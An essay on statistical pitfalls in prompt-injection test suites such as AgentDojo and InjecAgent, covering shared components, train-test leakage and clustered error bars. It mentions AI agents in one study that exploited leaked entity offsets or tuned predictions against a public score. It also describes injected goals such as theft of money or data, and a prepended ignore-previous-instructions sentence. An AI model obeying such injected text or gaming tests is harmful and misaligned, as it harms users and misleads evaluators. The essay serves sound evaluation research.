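# Shared structure and leakage in test sets built by combining parts

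## How combined test sets are built and what their cases share

A test set is a collection of cases that researchers use to measure how an AI system performs. Designers of safety and security tests often write two short lists, such as tasks and attackers' goals, and use a program to pair every entry on one list with every entry on the other. The resulting crossed test set can hold hundreds or thousands of cases built from far fewer reusable components. Cases that share a component resemble one another, which may make a system look more robust than it is or may only make the result look too certain.

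*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a widely used example. It tests AI agents, which are language models that act through software tools such as an email client or a banking site, against prompt injection. In this kind of attack, an attacker plants instructions in data the agent will read, hoping it will obey them as if they came from the user. In one case, the user asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a file, while the attacker wants it to send as much money as possible to another account. The test program puts the attacker's instruction in data the agent will come across during the task, runs the agent, and then checks in the simulated bank whether the agent paid the bill and whether it sent the attacker the money.

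The suite has 97 user tasks and 27 attacker goals, divided among four simulated workplaces. The designers paired every task with every goal in the same workplace, but not across workplaces, because a goal about hotel bookings, for example, wouldn't make sense in a bank. This gives 629 cases, compared with 2,619 if every task were paired with every goal. A later version has more goals in one workplace and 949 cases in total.

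| Workplace | User tasks | Goals (2024) | Cases (2024) | Goals (later) | Cases (later) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace (email, calendar, files) | 40 | 6 | 240 | 14 | 560 |
| Banking | 16 | 9 | 144 | 9 | 144 |
| Travel | 20 | 7 | 140 | 7 | 140 |
| Slack (team messaging) | 21 | 5 | 105 | 5 | 105 |
| Total | 97 | 27 | 629 | 35 | 949 |

*agentdojo inspect*, a US government offshoot of the suite, added Workspace goals about stealing data in bulk, and the main project has since adopted them. As the table shows, joining each of the eight extra goals to 40 existing tasks added 320 cases and raised Workspace's share of the suite from 38% to 59%. An average over all cases now depends mostly on how an agent responds to the 14 Workspace goals. Versions also differ in smaller ways. Inspect Evals' *AgentDojo*, a copy in a public library of evaluations, has 20 Slack tasks, which gives it 944 cases.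 Two teams that both report AgentDojo results may therefore not have run the same test.

These suites measure robustness, the degree to which a system keeps behaving properly when someone tries to make it misbehave. The usual figure is the attack success rate, the share of test cases in which the attacker achieves their goal. A lower rate means the system is more robust.

AgentDojo's designers took the idea of crossing from *INJECAGENT* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2024), which has an even simpler construction. Each of its 17 user requests comes with a prepared tool response that has a gap in it, such as a page of dentist reviews with the text of one review missing. Any of 62 attacker instructions can fill each gap, which gives 1,054 cases. Thirty of the instructions would harm the user directly, for example by unlocking the front door, and the other 32 would steal data. A direct-harm attack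 succeeds if the agent's next action is to call the harmful tool, while a theft succeeds only if the agent both fetches the data and sends them off. An agent built on GPT-4 failed about 24% of the cases. The figure rose to 47% when Zhan and colleagues put one fixed sentence in front of every attacker instruction, telling the agent to ignore what came before. That sentence is another component, shared by every case in the harder setting.

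*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model will pick a harmful tool when a safe tool is supposed to do the same job, and whether pressure makes that more likely. It combines each of 979 scenarios with each of six kinds of pressure, such as a lack of time or resources, to make 5,874 tasks. (The paper sometimes calls all 5,874 "scenarios", though only 979 are distinct.) Each scenario is deliberately reused under every pressure, so a difference in results between two pressures cannot come from one of them having easier scenarios.

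Papers from 2026 still build test sets this way. *AgentDyn* (2026) keeps the same division into user tasks and injection tasks. *SecPO* (2026) runs attacks that adapt to the defence on 80 AgentDojo pairs. Of these, 48 come from crossing eight Workspace tasks with six goals, and another 12 from crossing three Travel tasks with four goals. *Render Before Reading* (2026) adds a third list, of seven attack wordings, and tries each wording on 130 task–goal pairs, which gives 910 trials for each model and channel. Its success rate is the fraction of pairs for which at least one wording succeeds, so it is calculated from 130 outcomes rather than 910.

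### Why designers combine parts

The obvious reason to combine parts is that it saves work. AgentDojo's 629 cases need only 124 components, and Debenedetti and colleagues gave each component its own checking function. The function for a user task checks whether the agent did the job, and the function for an attacker's goal checks whether the attacker achieved it. Together they score the whole suite without a human reader or a language model as judge. A model judge would be risky here because an instruction that hijacks the agent might hijack the judge as well.

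Building cases from shared parts also makes quality control easier. Zhan and colleagues had GPT-4 draft their attacker instructions, then read them and found that about 30% lacked some detail the agent would need, so the attack would have failed for a reason unrelated to robustness. They repaired these by hand. They had to read only 62 instructions rather than 1,054 finished cases, but any fault they missed would appear in 17 cases. Sehwag and colleagues needed far more scenarios and judged it infeasible to write them by hand, so they had a language model generate them and ran automatic checks that each one was solvable.

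Crossing parts also improves coverage, because some failures depend on the pair rather than on either part alone. One AgentDojo defence has the agent choose the tools it needs before it reads any untrusted data, then blocks the rest. If the user asks for a summary of their emails, the agent can't send any, so an attack that depends on sending email fails. But in 17% of the test cases, the tools for the user's task are also enough for the attacker's, and the defence gives no protection. A designer who tried each attacker goal with only one user task could easily miss this.

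### What two cases can have in common

Test cases can overlap in several ways, both with each other and with the training data, the examples the system learned from.

The simplest form of shared structure is an exact duplicate. For its attack-free runs, the test program in *Render Before Reading* deletes the injected text but keeps the schedule of task–goal pairs, so the agent may receive the identical user task repeatedly.

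A near-duplicate differs only trivially from the original, like a recompressed copy of a photograph or a sentence with one word swapped, but which differences are trivial depends on the system. In *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents*, Alizadeh, Samei and colleagues (2025) tried four injected requests, all built on the same sentence, on the Banking tasks. The request for the user's account balance and address succeeded against Claude 3.5 Sonnet 93% of the time, while the request for the password never succeeded. Any program that compares strings would rate these two requests as very similar, but you could infer very little about one result from the other.

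Semantic duplicates have the same content in different words. AgentDojo has a calendar task that exists in two such versions. Both request the number of appointments the user has on a certain day, but the 2024 paper's version adds "Please summarize the descriptions", while the Inspect Evals copy adds "Please give me a summary of the description for each appointment". For an agent, practising on one version would amount to practising on the other. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which paraphrased test items were not caught by the string-matching filters that developers use to keep test data out of training.

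Cases that share a component are only partly the same. The goal of sending a phishing link to Alice appears in 21 Slack cases, each with a different user task, so no two are duplicates.

Finally, two cases can share a source without sharing any content. Two scans of one patient may have no matching pixels, but they show the same body, and a program that has learned to recognise the patient can give the right diagnosis without identifying signs of disease.

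Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, collected reports of leakage affecting 294 papers in 17 scientific fields and sorted the errors into eight types under three headings. The first heading, poor separation of training data from test data, has four types: having no test set, preparing both sets together, using the test set to choose features, and leaving duplicates in the data. The second has a single type, the use of features that the model should not have, such as a record of blood-pressure drugs in a model meant to predict high blood pressure. The third, a test set that does not represent the population of scientific interest, has three types: test data older than the training data, dependence between training and test samples, and biased sampling.

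Exact duplicates fall under poor separation, and the patient with two scans falls under dependence. Kapoor and Narayanan do not list shared components by name, but their example of proteins from one family landing on both sides of a split is close. They count dependence as leakage unless the claim concerns a population with the same dependence. This exception is important for crossed test sets. Whether their shared parts count as leakage depends on the target population, the set of cases the result is meant to describe. If an AgentDojo score is meant to describe these particular goals, reusing them does no harm. But most readers will take the score to cover whatever attackers think of next, and for that claim the reuse would count as leakage.

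### A score that is too high, an error bar that is too narrow

Overlap can distort either the score or the margin of error of a test result without affecting the other. The score is too favorable if the system would do worse on the target population. (For an attack success rate, a favorable score is a low one.) The margin of error is too narrow if another equally reasonable choice of components could easily have changed the score by more than the stated margin.

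Suppose an agent that has had no exposure to AgentDojo follows exactly one of the nine Banking goals, whatever the user has asked for. It fails 16 of the 144 cases, an attack success rate of 11%. If the designers had written nine other goals, none or two of them might have worked on this agent, and the rate would have been 0% or 22%. The standard error, the usual measure of chance variation, is 2.6 percentage points if all 144 cases are treated as independent but 10.5 if only the nine goals are, so the result is much less certain than the number of cases suggests. This chance error can raise or lower the rate, and pairing every user task with every goal does not in itself make the agent look safer than it is.

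That push normally requires the test's components to reach the system beforehand, through training, tuning (adjusting settings such as an alarm threshold), or selection, in which developers try several versions and keep the one that scores best. Leakage, in the usual narrower sense, is information about the test cases reaching the system in one of these ways.

Prasad and colleagues built artificial prediction tasks that show how this works. In one of them every record belongs to an entity, such as a user or a device, and the value to predict is

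$$y = \beta^{\top}x + b_e + \text{noise}$$

where $x$ stands for the record's measured features. A program can honestly learn the part $\beta^{\top}x$. The offset $b_e$ is a random number peculiar to entity $e$ and has nothing to do with the features. If the same entities occur in training and test data, however, the program can average an entity's training values, recover $b_e$, and score far better than any honest method. With new entities the advantage disappears. When Prasad and colleagues set seven AI agents to work on this task and on a similar one with planted near-duplicates, the solutions that their judges classed as exploiting the shortcut had a prediction error that was worse by a median of about 1.0 on fresh data. For the remaining solutions the gap was 0.01. Read "attacker's goal" for "entity", and this is the worry about crossed test sets: a defence may recognise a goal it has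 met before without having learned anything about attacks in general.

Selection can inflate a score even when no rows are shared. In another of their tasks, the labels are coin flips, so no method can legitimately beat 50%. An agent can still raise its public score by repeatedly adjusting its predictions and keeping the changes that score better, but the gain disappears on new labels.

Whether parts of the test cases also appear in training depends on how researchers divide the data. Zhu and Yang (2026), in *Governing Execution Risk in Agentic AI Systems*, trained an attack generator and a defence on AgentDojo, using 559 task–goal pairs for training and 141 others for testing. They divided the data by pair, so no test pair occurs in training. But each Workspace goal belongs to 29 of the pairs they used, so under a random split practically every task and goal in the test also appears in training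 as part of a different pair. Splitting by component would have kept the test tasks and goals out of training entirely. The figures therefore describe performance on new combinations of familiar tasks and goals, though this does not prove that they are inflated.

In *SecOPD*, by contrast, Peng, Lian and colleagues (2026) trained a defence on some 19,000 examples from a general instruction-following dataset and then tested it on the 949 AgentDojo pairs, so their training gave it no AgentDojo goals to memorise. The size of the improvement is still uncertain. They report an attack success rate of 4.7%, against 5.5% for an earlier defence, a difference of about eight pairs. A single Workspace goal appears in 40 pairs, so one goal that the two defences handle differently could account for the whole improvement.

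Published margins tend to ignore this. In the Inspect Evals results of June 2025, GPT-4o completes 68.8% ±4.8 of the user tasks when nobody attacks and 49.4% ±1.6 under attack. Both rows use the same 96 tasks, but the margin under attack is a third as wide because each task appears about ten times, with different goals. The ±1.6 matches what the textbook formula gives for 944 independent cases. It is too narrow, by an amount that depends on how similar the results are within a task and within a goal. The same page lists GPT-4o's attack success rate as 31.4% ±1.5, next to 47.7% from the public leaderboard, which is exactly 300 of the original 629 cases. The two runs differ in software as well as in the list of goals, so the whole gap can't be attributed to the goals, and for Claude 3.7 Sonnet the rate moved slightly the other way, from 7.3% to 8.5%. Still, a 16-point difference between two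 runs of nominally the same test is hard to reconcile with a margin of 1.5 points.

A score can be too high even if nothing from the test set could have reached training, because the designers may have chosen components that are easier than the target population. Kapoor and Narayanan count this as leakage too, under biased sampling, and give the example of a study on predicting autism that left out the borderline cases, which are often the hardest to diagnose. In a crossed test set, an easy goal makes every case that contains it easier. This problem comes from the designers' choice of goals and would remain even if they used each goal only once.

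## The view that shared components inflate the score

Biologists met this problem years before anyone tested AI agents. Many of their programs make predictions about pairs, such as whether two proteins bind or whether a drug acts on a protein. To check a program, researchers usually set aside a random portion of the pairs whose answer they know, train the program on the rest, and score it on the portion they set aside. Repeating this with different random portions is called cross-validation. Park and Marcotte (2012), in *A flaw in the typical evaluation scheme for pair-input computational predictions*, argued that the resulting score mostly reflects how well the program does on the easiest kind of pair.

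### Three classes of test pair

Park and Marcotte sorted test pairs into three classes by how many of the two proteins occur in training pairs. In class C1 both do, though not with each other. In C2 only one does, and in C3 neither does. Their toy example has nine proteins, which can form 36 pairs. Eight are training pairs, and the other 28 are divided among the three classes.

They then ran seven prediction methods on large sets of yeast and human data. Four were support vector machines, a standard technique for separating two categories, one was a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, and two used heuristics. All seven performed differently on the three classes, often by a large margin. *Predicting protein-protein interactions via multivariate mutual information of protein sequences* gives figures for a later method on the same yeast data. Its AUC, the chance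 that a program ranks a random interacting pair above a random non-interacting one, was 0.82 in both ordinary cross-validation and C1, but only 0.62 on C2 and 0.61 on C3. Guessing would give 0.5. *SPRINT*, which compares five methods on Park and Marcotte's data, also reports nearly equal results for cross-validation and C1, with lower results on C2 and still lower ones on C3.

Cross-validation agrees so closely with C1 because it tests almost nothing else. More than 99% of the pairs in Park and Marcotte's random test sets belonged to C1. Among the 240 million possible pairs of human proteins, by contrast, they put C1 at 19.2%, C2 at 49.2% and C3 at 31.6%. If human proteins behaved like the yeast ones, a score of 0.82 in cross-validation would correspond to something like 0.66 across all human pairs. (This is a rough figure, because AUCs for separate classes don't average exactly.)

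A fall from C1 to C3 doesn't prove that shared proteins inflated the score. Unfamiliar proteins may simply be harder, even for a program that has learned some real biology, and Park and Marcotte attribute only part of the difference to some proteins being more common among the positive training examples than among the negative ones. A better test is to remove the biological information. *Improved k-mer Based Prediction of Protein-Protein Interactions with Chaos Game Representation* (Veevers and MacLean, 2023) describes an experiment in which Eid and colleagues (2021) did this by masking the protein sequences. Models still reached an AUC of 0.99 on existing benchmarks, so they must have been using the make-up of the dataset, for example which proteins appear in many interacting pairs. I think this is the hardest of the protein results to explain in any other way.

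### What a system can learn from the parts alone

The same thing can happen with any crossed test set, and a little algebra shows how. Write the result for task $i$ and goal $j$ as

$$y_{ij} = \mu + \alpha_i + \beta_j + \gamma_{ij}$$

where $\mu$ is the overall mean, $\alpha_i$ is the effect of the task, $\beta_j$ is the effect of the goal, and $\gamma_{ij}$ is the interaction, meaning whatever is peculiar to that combination. An additive system learns the first three terms and ignores the fourth. It can still make a good prediction for a pair it has never met, because it can estimate $\alpha_i$ from other pairs with the same task and $\beta_j$ from other pairs with the same goal.

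Suppose that the effects vary independently, with variances $\sigma_\alpha^2$, $\sigma_\beta^2$ and $\sigma_\gamma^2$, and that the system has enough data to estimate the effects of familiar components exactly. Its average squared error is then

- $\sigma_\gamma^2$ for an old task with an old goal,
- $\sigma_\beta^2 + \sigma_\gamma^2$ for an old task with a new goal,
- $\sigma_\alpha^2 + \sigma_\beta^2 + \sigma_\gamma^2$ when both are new.

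A random split measures the first of these errors, so its result underestimates the error on new goals by $\sigma_\beta^2$. This inflates the score a lot when the goal largely decides the outcome, and hardly at all when all goals have about the same effect.

Take an extreme case. A developer crosses 10 user tasks with 10 instructions, five malicious and five harmless, and trains a detector to tell which pairs contain an attack. The correct label depends on the instruction alone. The developer draws 80 of the 100 pairs at random for training and tests on the other 20. A lookup table that stores one label per instruction will now be right on practically every test pair. It fails only if all ten pairs containing some instruction land in the test set, and for a given instruction the probability of that is

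$$\binom{90}{10}\Big/\binom{100}{20} \approx 1.1 \times 10^{-8}$$

or about once in 100 million draws. Yet the table contains no information about what makes an instruction malicious. Give it a new instruction and it has to guess, which is right half the time.

The developer could have discovered this without collecting more data by using a component-level split, which keeps every pair that contains a held-out component out of training. Holding out two instructions leaves 80 pairs for training and 20 for testing, as before, but the table's score drops from about 100% to 50%. The developer has to hold out the right component, though. Holding out two user tasks would also give an 80/20 split, but the table would still score 100% because every instruction would remain in training. Holding out two tasks and two instructions together tests the case in which both are new, but it leaves only 64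 training pairs and four test pairs, and discards the 32 pairs that mix old with new. Patient-level splits in medical imaging and leave-one-dataset-out tests of attack detectors follow the same principle, with a patient or a whole dataset as the component.

Zhu and Yang's random division of AgentDojo pairs would not expose a defence that worked like the lookup table. But real defences have more information than a table does. A language model may recognise a new instruction as malicious using what it has already learned about language and fraud, so the fall to 50% is the worst case rather than a forecast.

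Pahikkala, Numminen and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Concordance Index*, designed a measure that gives no credit for additive knowledge. It takes two drugs, $d$ and $d'$, and two targets, $t$ and $t^*$, and looks at the sign of

$$f(d,t) - f(d,t^*) - f(d',t) + f(d',t^*)$$

where $f$ is the predicted strength of the effect. The score is the share of such foursomes in which the sign agrees with the measured data. If $f$ is a sum of a drug term and a target term, everything cancels, the expression is zero, and the system scores exactly 0.5, the same as guessing.

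User tasks and attack goals can interact in AgentDojo under the defence that blocks every tool the user's task doesn't need. An attack that sends an email may work when the user has asked the agent to send one, and fail when the user has asked for a calendar entry. An attack that creates a calendar entry may fail in the first case and work in the second. Adding a task effect to a goal effect can't reproduce this pattern, because each task and each goal has one successful attack and one failed attack.

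Pahikkala and colleagues simulated 200 drugs and 200 targets to see how much credit ordinary measures give for knowing the parts. They labelled a pair positive if exactly one of two conditions held, one about the drug and the other about the target, and flipped 5% of the labels at random. The label therefore depended on the combination, but the conditions were unbalanced enough that giving each drug its most common label would be right for 80% of pairs before the flips. Fairly trivial methods, which did little more than add up the training labels for a drug or a target, performed well on the ordinary measures. Only the two methods able to represent combinations scored above 0.5 on the new measure, and only when both the drug and the target were familiar. Pahikkala and colleagues also prove that a system with no information about drugs and targets beyond their identities cannot, on average,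 predict interactions for a new drug or a new target at all.

A simulation can only show that a measure could be misleading. But Pahikkala and colleagues also cite work from 2022 in which additive models were highly competitive on several real biomedical benchmarks. On those benchmarks at least, information about each part separately was enough for a good score.

### Splitting by drug and by protein structure

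*Pharmacogenomic Knowledge Graph Augmentation for Graph Neural Network-Based Drug-Drug Interaction Prediction* (Dietrich, 2026) directly compares the two kinds of split, using a neural network trained to predict from molecular structure whether two drugs interact. The AUC was 0.863 with a pair-level split, which divided the pairs at random into 61,044 for training and 15,262 for testing. Dietrich then set aside a fifth of the drugs and moved every pair containing one of them into the test set, leaving 49,780 pairs for training and 26,526 for testing. The AUC fell to 0.639. An earlier version of the network had shown a gap of about 0.25.

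Some of the fall may come from having 18% fewer training pairs. But the drug-level test is also milder than it sounds. If drugs have roughly equal numbers of partners, about nine in ten of its test pairs contain one new drug and one familiar one, so it mainly measures C2. The figures come from a single-author preprint that reports the best point in each training run, and I'd trust the size of the gap more than either score.

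Dietrich also gave the network information about which liver enzymes process each drug and which ones the drug blocks or boosts. This barely narrowed the gap, from about 0.25 to 0.224. Only 6.2% of the drugs had any such information, so the result is weak evidence that background knowledge doesn't help with new drugs.

Splitting by component also requires knowing when two components are the same, which is difficult. *Revealing Data Leakage in Protein Interaction Benchmarks* (2024) compares the surfaces where proteins touch in protein complexes, which are groups of proteins bound together. The researchers drew five samples of about 50,000 interactions from a public database, split each 90/10 into training and test sets by several common methods, and counted the test interactions that had a near-duplicate in the training set.

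| How the researchers divided the data | Test interactions with a near-duplicate in training |
|---|---|
| By individual interaction | 86% |
| By database entry | 65% |
| By date of entry | 61% |
| By similarity of protein sequence | 30% |

The last method is strict. It groups proteins that share at least 30% of their sequence and keeps connected groups on the same side of the split. But proteins with quite different sequences can fold into similar shapes and touch in nearly the same way, so the method still misses many duplicates.

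Splitting a dataset according to how it was made can reduce overlap between training and test data more than a general rule does. For one benchmark of 343 interactions, a common kind of split left 56% of test interactions with a near-duplicate in training, while a grouping that the benchmark's makers had prepared with expert help left none. Another dataset contains nearly six million computer-generated arrangements of 232 complexes. Dividing the arrangements at random would give nearly every test case a close relative in training, but dividing by complex reduces this to under 1%. These percentages measure overlap and don't show how much it raised scores, but they suggest that a security tester who holds out the goal "send Alice a phishing link" should also hold out "send Bob a phishing link".

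Strict separation can discard most of the data, however. Veevers and MacLean wanted datasets in which no protein, or close relative of one, appears in more than one interaction. Their pruning method kept 3,282 of 36,139 interactions in one database and 183 of 1,220 in another. Discarding repeats at random would have kept fewer, about 1,893 and 132 on average. The remaining data may at least be better for learning. Veevers and MacLean cite Hamp and Rost (2015), who found that programs did worse on unseen proteins after training on several pairs per protein than after training on one.

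### Word pairs

Language researchers found a similar shortcut in programs that judge whether one word names a broader category than another, as "animal" does for "dog". Levy and colleagues (2015) called it lexical memorisation. A program can learn that "animal" is usually a category word and then answer yes whatever the other word is. In an example from *Relational Word Embeddings* (2019), such a program could rate "screen–animal" as highly as "dog–animal".

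The design of the programs makes this easy. Many of them represent each word as a list of numbers, join the two lists, and apply a linear rule:

$$\text{score}(x,y) = w_1^{\top}x + w_2^{\top}y$$

This is a sum of one term for each word, with no interaction, so changing "dog" to "screen" changes the score by the same amount whether the second word is "animal" or "furniture". *Integrating Multiplicative Features into Supervised Distributional Methods for Lexical Entailment* (2018) reports that Levy and colleagues themselves said that the linear form of most of these methods limited what the methods could learn about the relation between words.

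Levy and colleagues recommended a lexical split, in which training and test data have no words in common. In *Improving Hypernymy Detection with an Integrated Path-based and Distributional Method*, Shwartz, Goldberg and Dagan (2016) noticed that separating only the test words isn't enough. Developers choose a program's settings using a validation set, and if that set shares words with the training data, they will favour settings that reward memorisation. Shwartz and colleagues therefore gave all three sets separate vocabularies. The same precaution would apply to anyone tuning a defence on familiar attacker goals before testing it on new ones.

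The size of the effect is in dispute. *Hypernyms under Siege* (2016) repeated its experiments with a lexical split and reported that the performance of trained methods "did not decrease dramatically". According to the paper, Levy and colleagues' split had discarded about half the pairs and divided the rest equally, which left a rather small training set. A shortage of data may therefore have caused some of the fall that Levy and colleagues attributed to memorisation. Dietrich's comparison has the same weakness to a smaller degree. A fair comparison would shrink the random training set to the size of the component-level one.

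### New combinations of familiar requests

The tests described so far contained a new component, whereas *Known Intents, New Combinations* (Nandy, 2026) tested new combinations of familiar ones. The task is to identify every request in a sentence such as "play some jazz and then cancel my meeting". Nandy used ten kinds of request, which form 45 pairs. The systems were trained on single requests and 27 of the pairs, and the other 18 pairs were reserved for testing. Further tests used unfamiliar wording or put three requests in one sentence. The table gives the percentage of sentences in which a system identified exactly the right requests, averaged over three training runs.

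| System | Familiar pairs | New pairs | New pairs in unfamiliar wording | New triples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One label for each known combination | 100.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Whole sentence, separate score for each request | 100.0 | 81.4 | 15.5 | 0.0 |
| Small BERT language model | 100.0 | 91.5 | 11.0 | 0.0 |
| Splits the sentence into clauses | 95.2 | 95.7 | 49.8 | 91.1 |

The clause-splitting system ranks last on familiar pairs but first on every other test. Someone choosing a system by the first column alone would have picked the wrong one for users who combine requests freely.

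The strength of the evidence for the new ranking varies by column. On new pairs, the clause-splitter leads BERT by about four points, but BERT's results had a standard deviation of about ten points across the three runs. On triples the difference is very large, but no training sentence contained three requests, and the second and third systems in the table never learned to give three answers. Nandy's sentences are also mostly artificial. They were built by joining clauses with connecting phrases, which suits a system with hand-written rules for finding such phrases. In a smaller check with 240 manually written sentences, the clause-splitter got 97.5% of new pairs right, against 41.3% and 16.7% for the second and third systems.

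I think the wording column is more relevant to crossed test sets. Two of the systems handled new pairs of familiar requests fairly well, as the additive model would predict. When Nandy also changed the sentence templates, which are components too, those two systems' scores fell to 15.5% and 11.0%, and even the clause-splitter got only half right. Giving the clause-splitter the correct clause boundaries did not help, so it was failing to recognise the individual requests in unfamiliar words.

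A combination that looks new can also be equivalent to one seen in training. Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, trained small language-model-style networks to apply sequences of simple operations to strings of letters, such as sorting them or picking the most frequent one. Some different sequences always give the same result. For example, picking the most frequent letter and then sorting gives the same result as picking it alone. Networks trained only on final answers got almost no test sequences right when none had an equivalent in training, and about 80% when all did. These networks got none right when the operations were chosen so that no two sequences were equivalent. Networks trained to write out the intermediate steps were nearly perfect on new sequences of the same length, so the task was learnable.

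Accuracy depended heavily on how strictly "equivalent" was defined. When Pruthi and colleagues grouped sequences that agreed on as little as 1% of inputs, accuracy on supposedly unrelated test sequences was 4%. When they required 95% agreement, it was 84%, because many partly equivalent sequences now counted as unrelated and remained on both sides of the split. The protein researchers had the same problem with sequence similarity. In both cases, the rule for finding overlap missed much of it, so the training and test data were less separate than they seemed.

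Pruthi and colleagues found a similar pattern in Llama3-8B, a much larger model, when they asked it to predict the output of short programs. Further training helped substantially if it included other programs that did the same job as those in the test, but only minimally if it did not. They do not claim that this overlap is the only reason for the gain, since they had much less control over real programs than over strings of letters.

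### When familiar parts are what matters

However, a random split is the right test for a user who only needs predictions about new pairs of old parts. Shwartz and colleagues made this case for words. A program that has seen "animal" many times has learned that it is often a category word, which helps when the word appears with a new partner. *HyperLex* (2016), which describes a dataset of word pairs with both kinds of split, repeats their argument that a random split is closer to ordinary use, where a program has usually seen at least one of the two words before. Park and Marcotte concede the point for proteins, writing that ordinary cross-validation "may be just fine" for researchers who care only about C1, provided they state the limitation.

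The reply holds when the list of components is fixed, or nearly so, and the test pairs are typical of those that will come up in use. Dietrich's pair-level score is the relevant one for a pharmacist checking two long-established drugs, since both are familiar components. For a company developing a new drug, the drug-level score is the relevant one. A voice assistant with a fixed menu of ten functions won't have to handle new functions, though users will phrase their requests in new ways.

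An attacker can invent a new goal at any time, and has a reason to do so once developers have trained a defence on the published ones. User tasks may be much more predictable, for instance in a company whose agent does the same few jobs every day. The most useful test there would reuse the training tasks and hold out the goals. Park and Marcotte recommended reporting each class separately, which means three scores for pairs of proteins and four for pairs with two different kinds of member, such as a drug and a protein. For a defence trained on a crossed test set, the four scores would cover old and new tasks, each with old and new goals.

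Even with a closed list, a good average score can hide a failure that matters to the user. As Pahikkala and colleagues point out, an additive system ranks drugs in the same order for every target, so it always recommends the same "universal" best drug. However well it scores, it can't help a doctor work out which drug suits which disease. A prompt injection detector would have a similar problem if it classified instructions without regard to the user's task. It might learn that instructions to transfer money are usually attacks, do well on a random split, and then block a payment the user had asked for.

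## The view that shared components mainly cost precision

Many agents have not encountered any of a test's components in training, tuning or selection. For these agents, a statistician would make a milder criticism than Park and Marcotte's, which is that the average is sound but much less certain than one would expect from the number of test cases.

The first half of that claim follows from the model in the previous section. Suppose designers draw $I$ tasks and $J$ goals at random from large populations and test every pair. The average result is

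$$\bar{y} = \mu + \frac{1}{I}\sum_i \alpha_i + \frac{1}{J}\sum_j \beta_j + \frac{1}{IJ}\sum_{i,j}\gamma_{ij}$$

Over many repetitions of the draw, the last three terms average out to zero, so the expected score is $\mu$ however often each goal is reused. A test set is as likely to get nine easy goals as nine hard ones. In practice, designers write goals rather than draw them at random, so the population is whatever similar designers might have written, which could be tamer than what attackers try.

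### Clustered errors and the design effect

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a language-model test as a random draw from an unseen "super-population" of questions. If $n$ questions are independent and a share $p$ of the answers is right, the standard error is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. Reading tests break this assumption because they ask several questions about one passage, and a model that misunderstands the passage may get all of them wrong. Miller's remedy is the clustered standard error, which comes from the social sciences. For a large test it is very nearly

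$$SE_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{c} D_c^2} \qquad\text{with}\qquad D_c = \sum_{q \in c}(s_q - \bar{s})$$

Here $s_q$ is the score on question $q$, $\bar{s}$ is the average score, and $D_c$ is the sum of the deviations from that average in cluster $c$ (for example, all the questions about one passage). When a model tends to get the questions in a cluster all right or all wrong, the deviations add up, so $D_c$ is far from zero and the error grows. When the scores are unrelated, the deviations partly cancel and the result is close to the ordinary standard error.

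For Anthropic models on three public tests, Miller calculated the standard error with and without accounting for clustering, and the difference varied widely. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, accounting for clustering roughly tripled the standard error, from 0.44 to 1.34. On MGSM, which has 250 maths questions, each in ten languages, it rose from 0.86 to 1.62 percentage points. On RACE-H, another reading test, it rose only from 0.46 to 0.51.

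A shorter formula explains the difference. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, credits it to the survey statistician Leslie Kish (1965):

$$\text{design effect} = 1 + (m-1)\rho \qquad\qquad n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{\text{design effect}}$$

where $m$ is the number of cases in each cluster and $\rho$ is the intraclass correlation, which is 0 if cases in a cluster are no more alike than others and 1 if they always give the same result. The design effect is the factor by which clustering multiplies the variance of the average, and $n_{\text{eff}}$ is the effective sample size. For MGSM, the standard error grew by a factor of 1.88, so the variance grew by a factor of about 3.5. With ten versions of each question, that implies a $\rho$ of about 0.28, and the 2,500 answers are as informative as roughly 700 independent ones.

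### Two lists of components

Each MGSM answer belongs to a language as well as to a question, and each AgentDojo case belongs to both a task and a goal. Clustering by one of them ignores the other. For a crossed test set, the variance of the average is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar{y}) = \frac{\sigma_\alpha^2}{I} + \frac{\sigma_\beta^2}{J} + \frac{\sigma_\gamma^2}{IJ}$$

Here $\sigma_\alpha^2$ is the variance between tasks and $\sigma_\beta^2$ is the variance between goals. The residual variance $\sigma_\gamma^2$ covers variation specific to a pair, including chance differences between runs. Only this last term depends on the number of pairs. Adding tasks does not reduce the goal term, so the variance cannot fall below $\sigma_\beta^2/J$.

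Take 40 tasks and 14 goals, the size of AgentDojo's later Workspace suite, and an attack success rate of 10%. The total variance of a single outcome is $0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.09$. *Assume* that tasks account for 10% of it, goals for 30% and the residual for 60%. Then

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar{y}) = \frac{0.009}{40} + \frac{0.027}{14} + \frac{0.054}{560} = 0.00225$$

The standard error is 4.7 percentage points and the 95% margin is ±9.3, so the interval runs from below 1% to above 19%. Treating the 560 cases as independent would give ±2.5. As $0.09/0.00225 = 40$, the whole suite is worth 40 independent cases. The same answer comes from extending Kish's formula to two kinds of cluster:

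$$1 + (J-1)\rho_\alpha + (I-1)\rho_\beta = 1 + 13(0.1) + 39(0.3) = 14$$

where $\rho_\alpha$ and $\rho_\beta$ are the assumed shares for tasks and goals. Dividing 560 by 14 gives 40 again. An analyst who clustered by task alone would report ±3.8, which looks careful but misses most of the problem. Clustering by goal alone would give ±8.9.

Under the same assumptions, other designs would do as follows.

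| Design | Cases | 95% margin (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 40 tasks × 14 goals | 560 | ±9.3 |
| Half of those pairs, with each task and each goal used equally often | 280 | ±9.5 |
| 80 tasks × 14 goals | 1,120 | ±9.0 |
| 40 tasks × 28 goals | 1,120 | ±6.9 |
| 14 tasks × 40 goals | 560 | ±7.4 |

Doubling the number of tasks or leaving out half of the pairs barely changes the margin of error. Swapping the lengths of the two lists narrows it by almost two points without adding any cases.

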